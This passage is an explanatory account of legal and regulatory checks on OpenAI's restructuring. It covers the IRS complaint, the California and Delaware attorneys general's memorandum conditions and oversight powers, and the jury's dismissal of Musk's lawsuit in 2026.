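The Midas Project, a watchdog group, filed its own complaint about OpenAI with the IRS. Only the IRS can revoke a federal tax exemption or impose the section 4958 taxes, and California's attorney general had deferred to the IRS on OpenAI's tax status in April 2025. Federal law generally keeps IRS examinations confidential, so the lack of a public result does not show whether the agency investigated.

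The attorneys general had more visible influence. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review on 9 October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice credited her and California's Rob Bonta with prompting OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control. Both then agreed not to object to the recapitalization, subject to conditions.

Several conditions in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General are meant to give the nonprofit's control some practical effect. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's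 board decides if the two disagree.

The information rights only partly address a weakness that Salins and Friedlander identified in the second hospital, whose directors depended on executives with ties to the for-profit partner. Part-time directors still can't easily check the work of thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain called for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, but it assigns the training to the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

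The attorney general's own powers are mostly for monitoring. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. When OpenAI gives notice of a major change, the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum sets no fines, but the San Francisco Superior Court can resolve disputes under it, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

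Musk's lawsuit could have led to a much more drastic remedy. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

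On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

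The jury reached its verdict without deciding whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, or whether such a trust existed. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that none did, because Musk gave his $38 million without conditions. The jury also did not rule on whether the October 2025 deal was fair to the nonprofit. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, although the judge suggested this would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

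That leaves the attorneys general as the main public check on the new structure. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed judging OpenAI over the following year by five signs: how directors handled their two roles, whether the nonprofit appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise, whether it chose a qualified chief executive from outside the company, how well it funded the safety committee, and how much OpenAI disclosed.

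One of these overlaps with a binding condition that required the nonprofit to have, by 28 October 2026, a second director who did not sit on the company's board. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but the memorandum does not require a public account of whether OpenAI has kept each of its promises.
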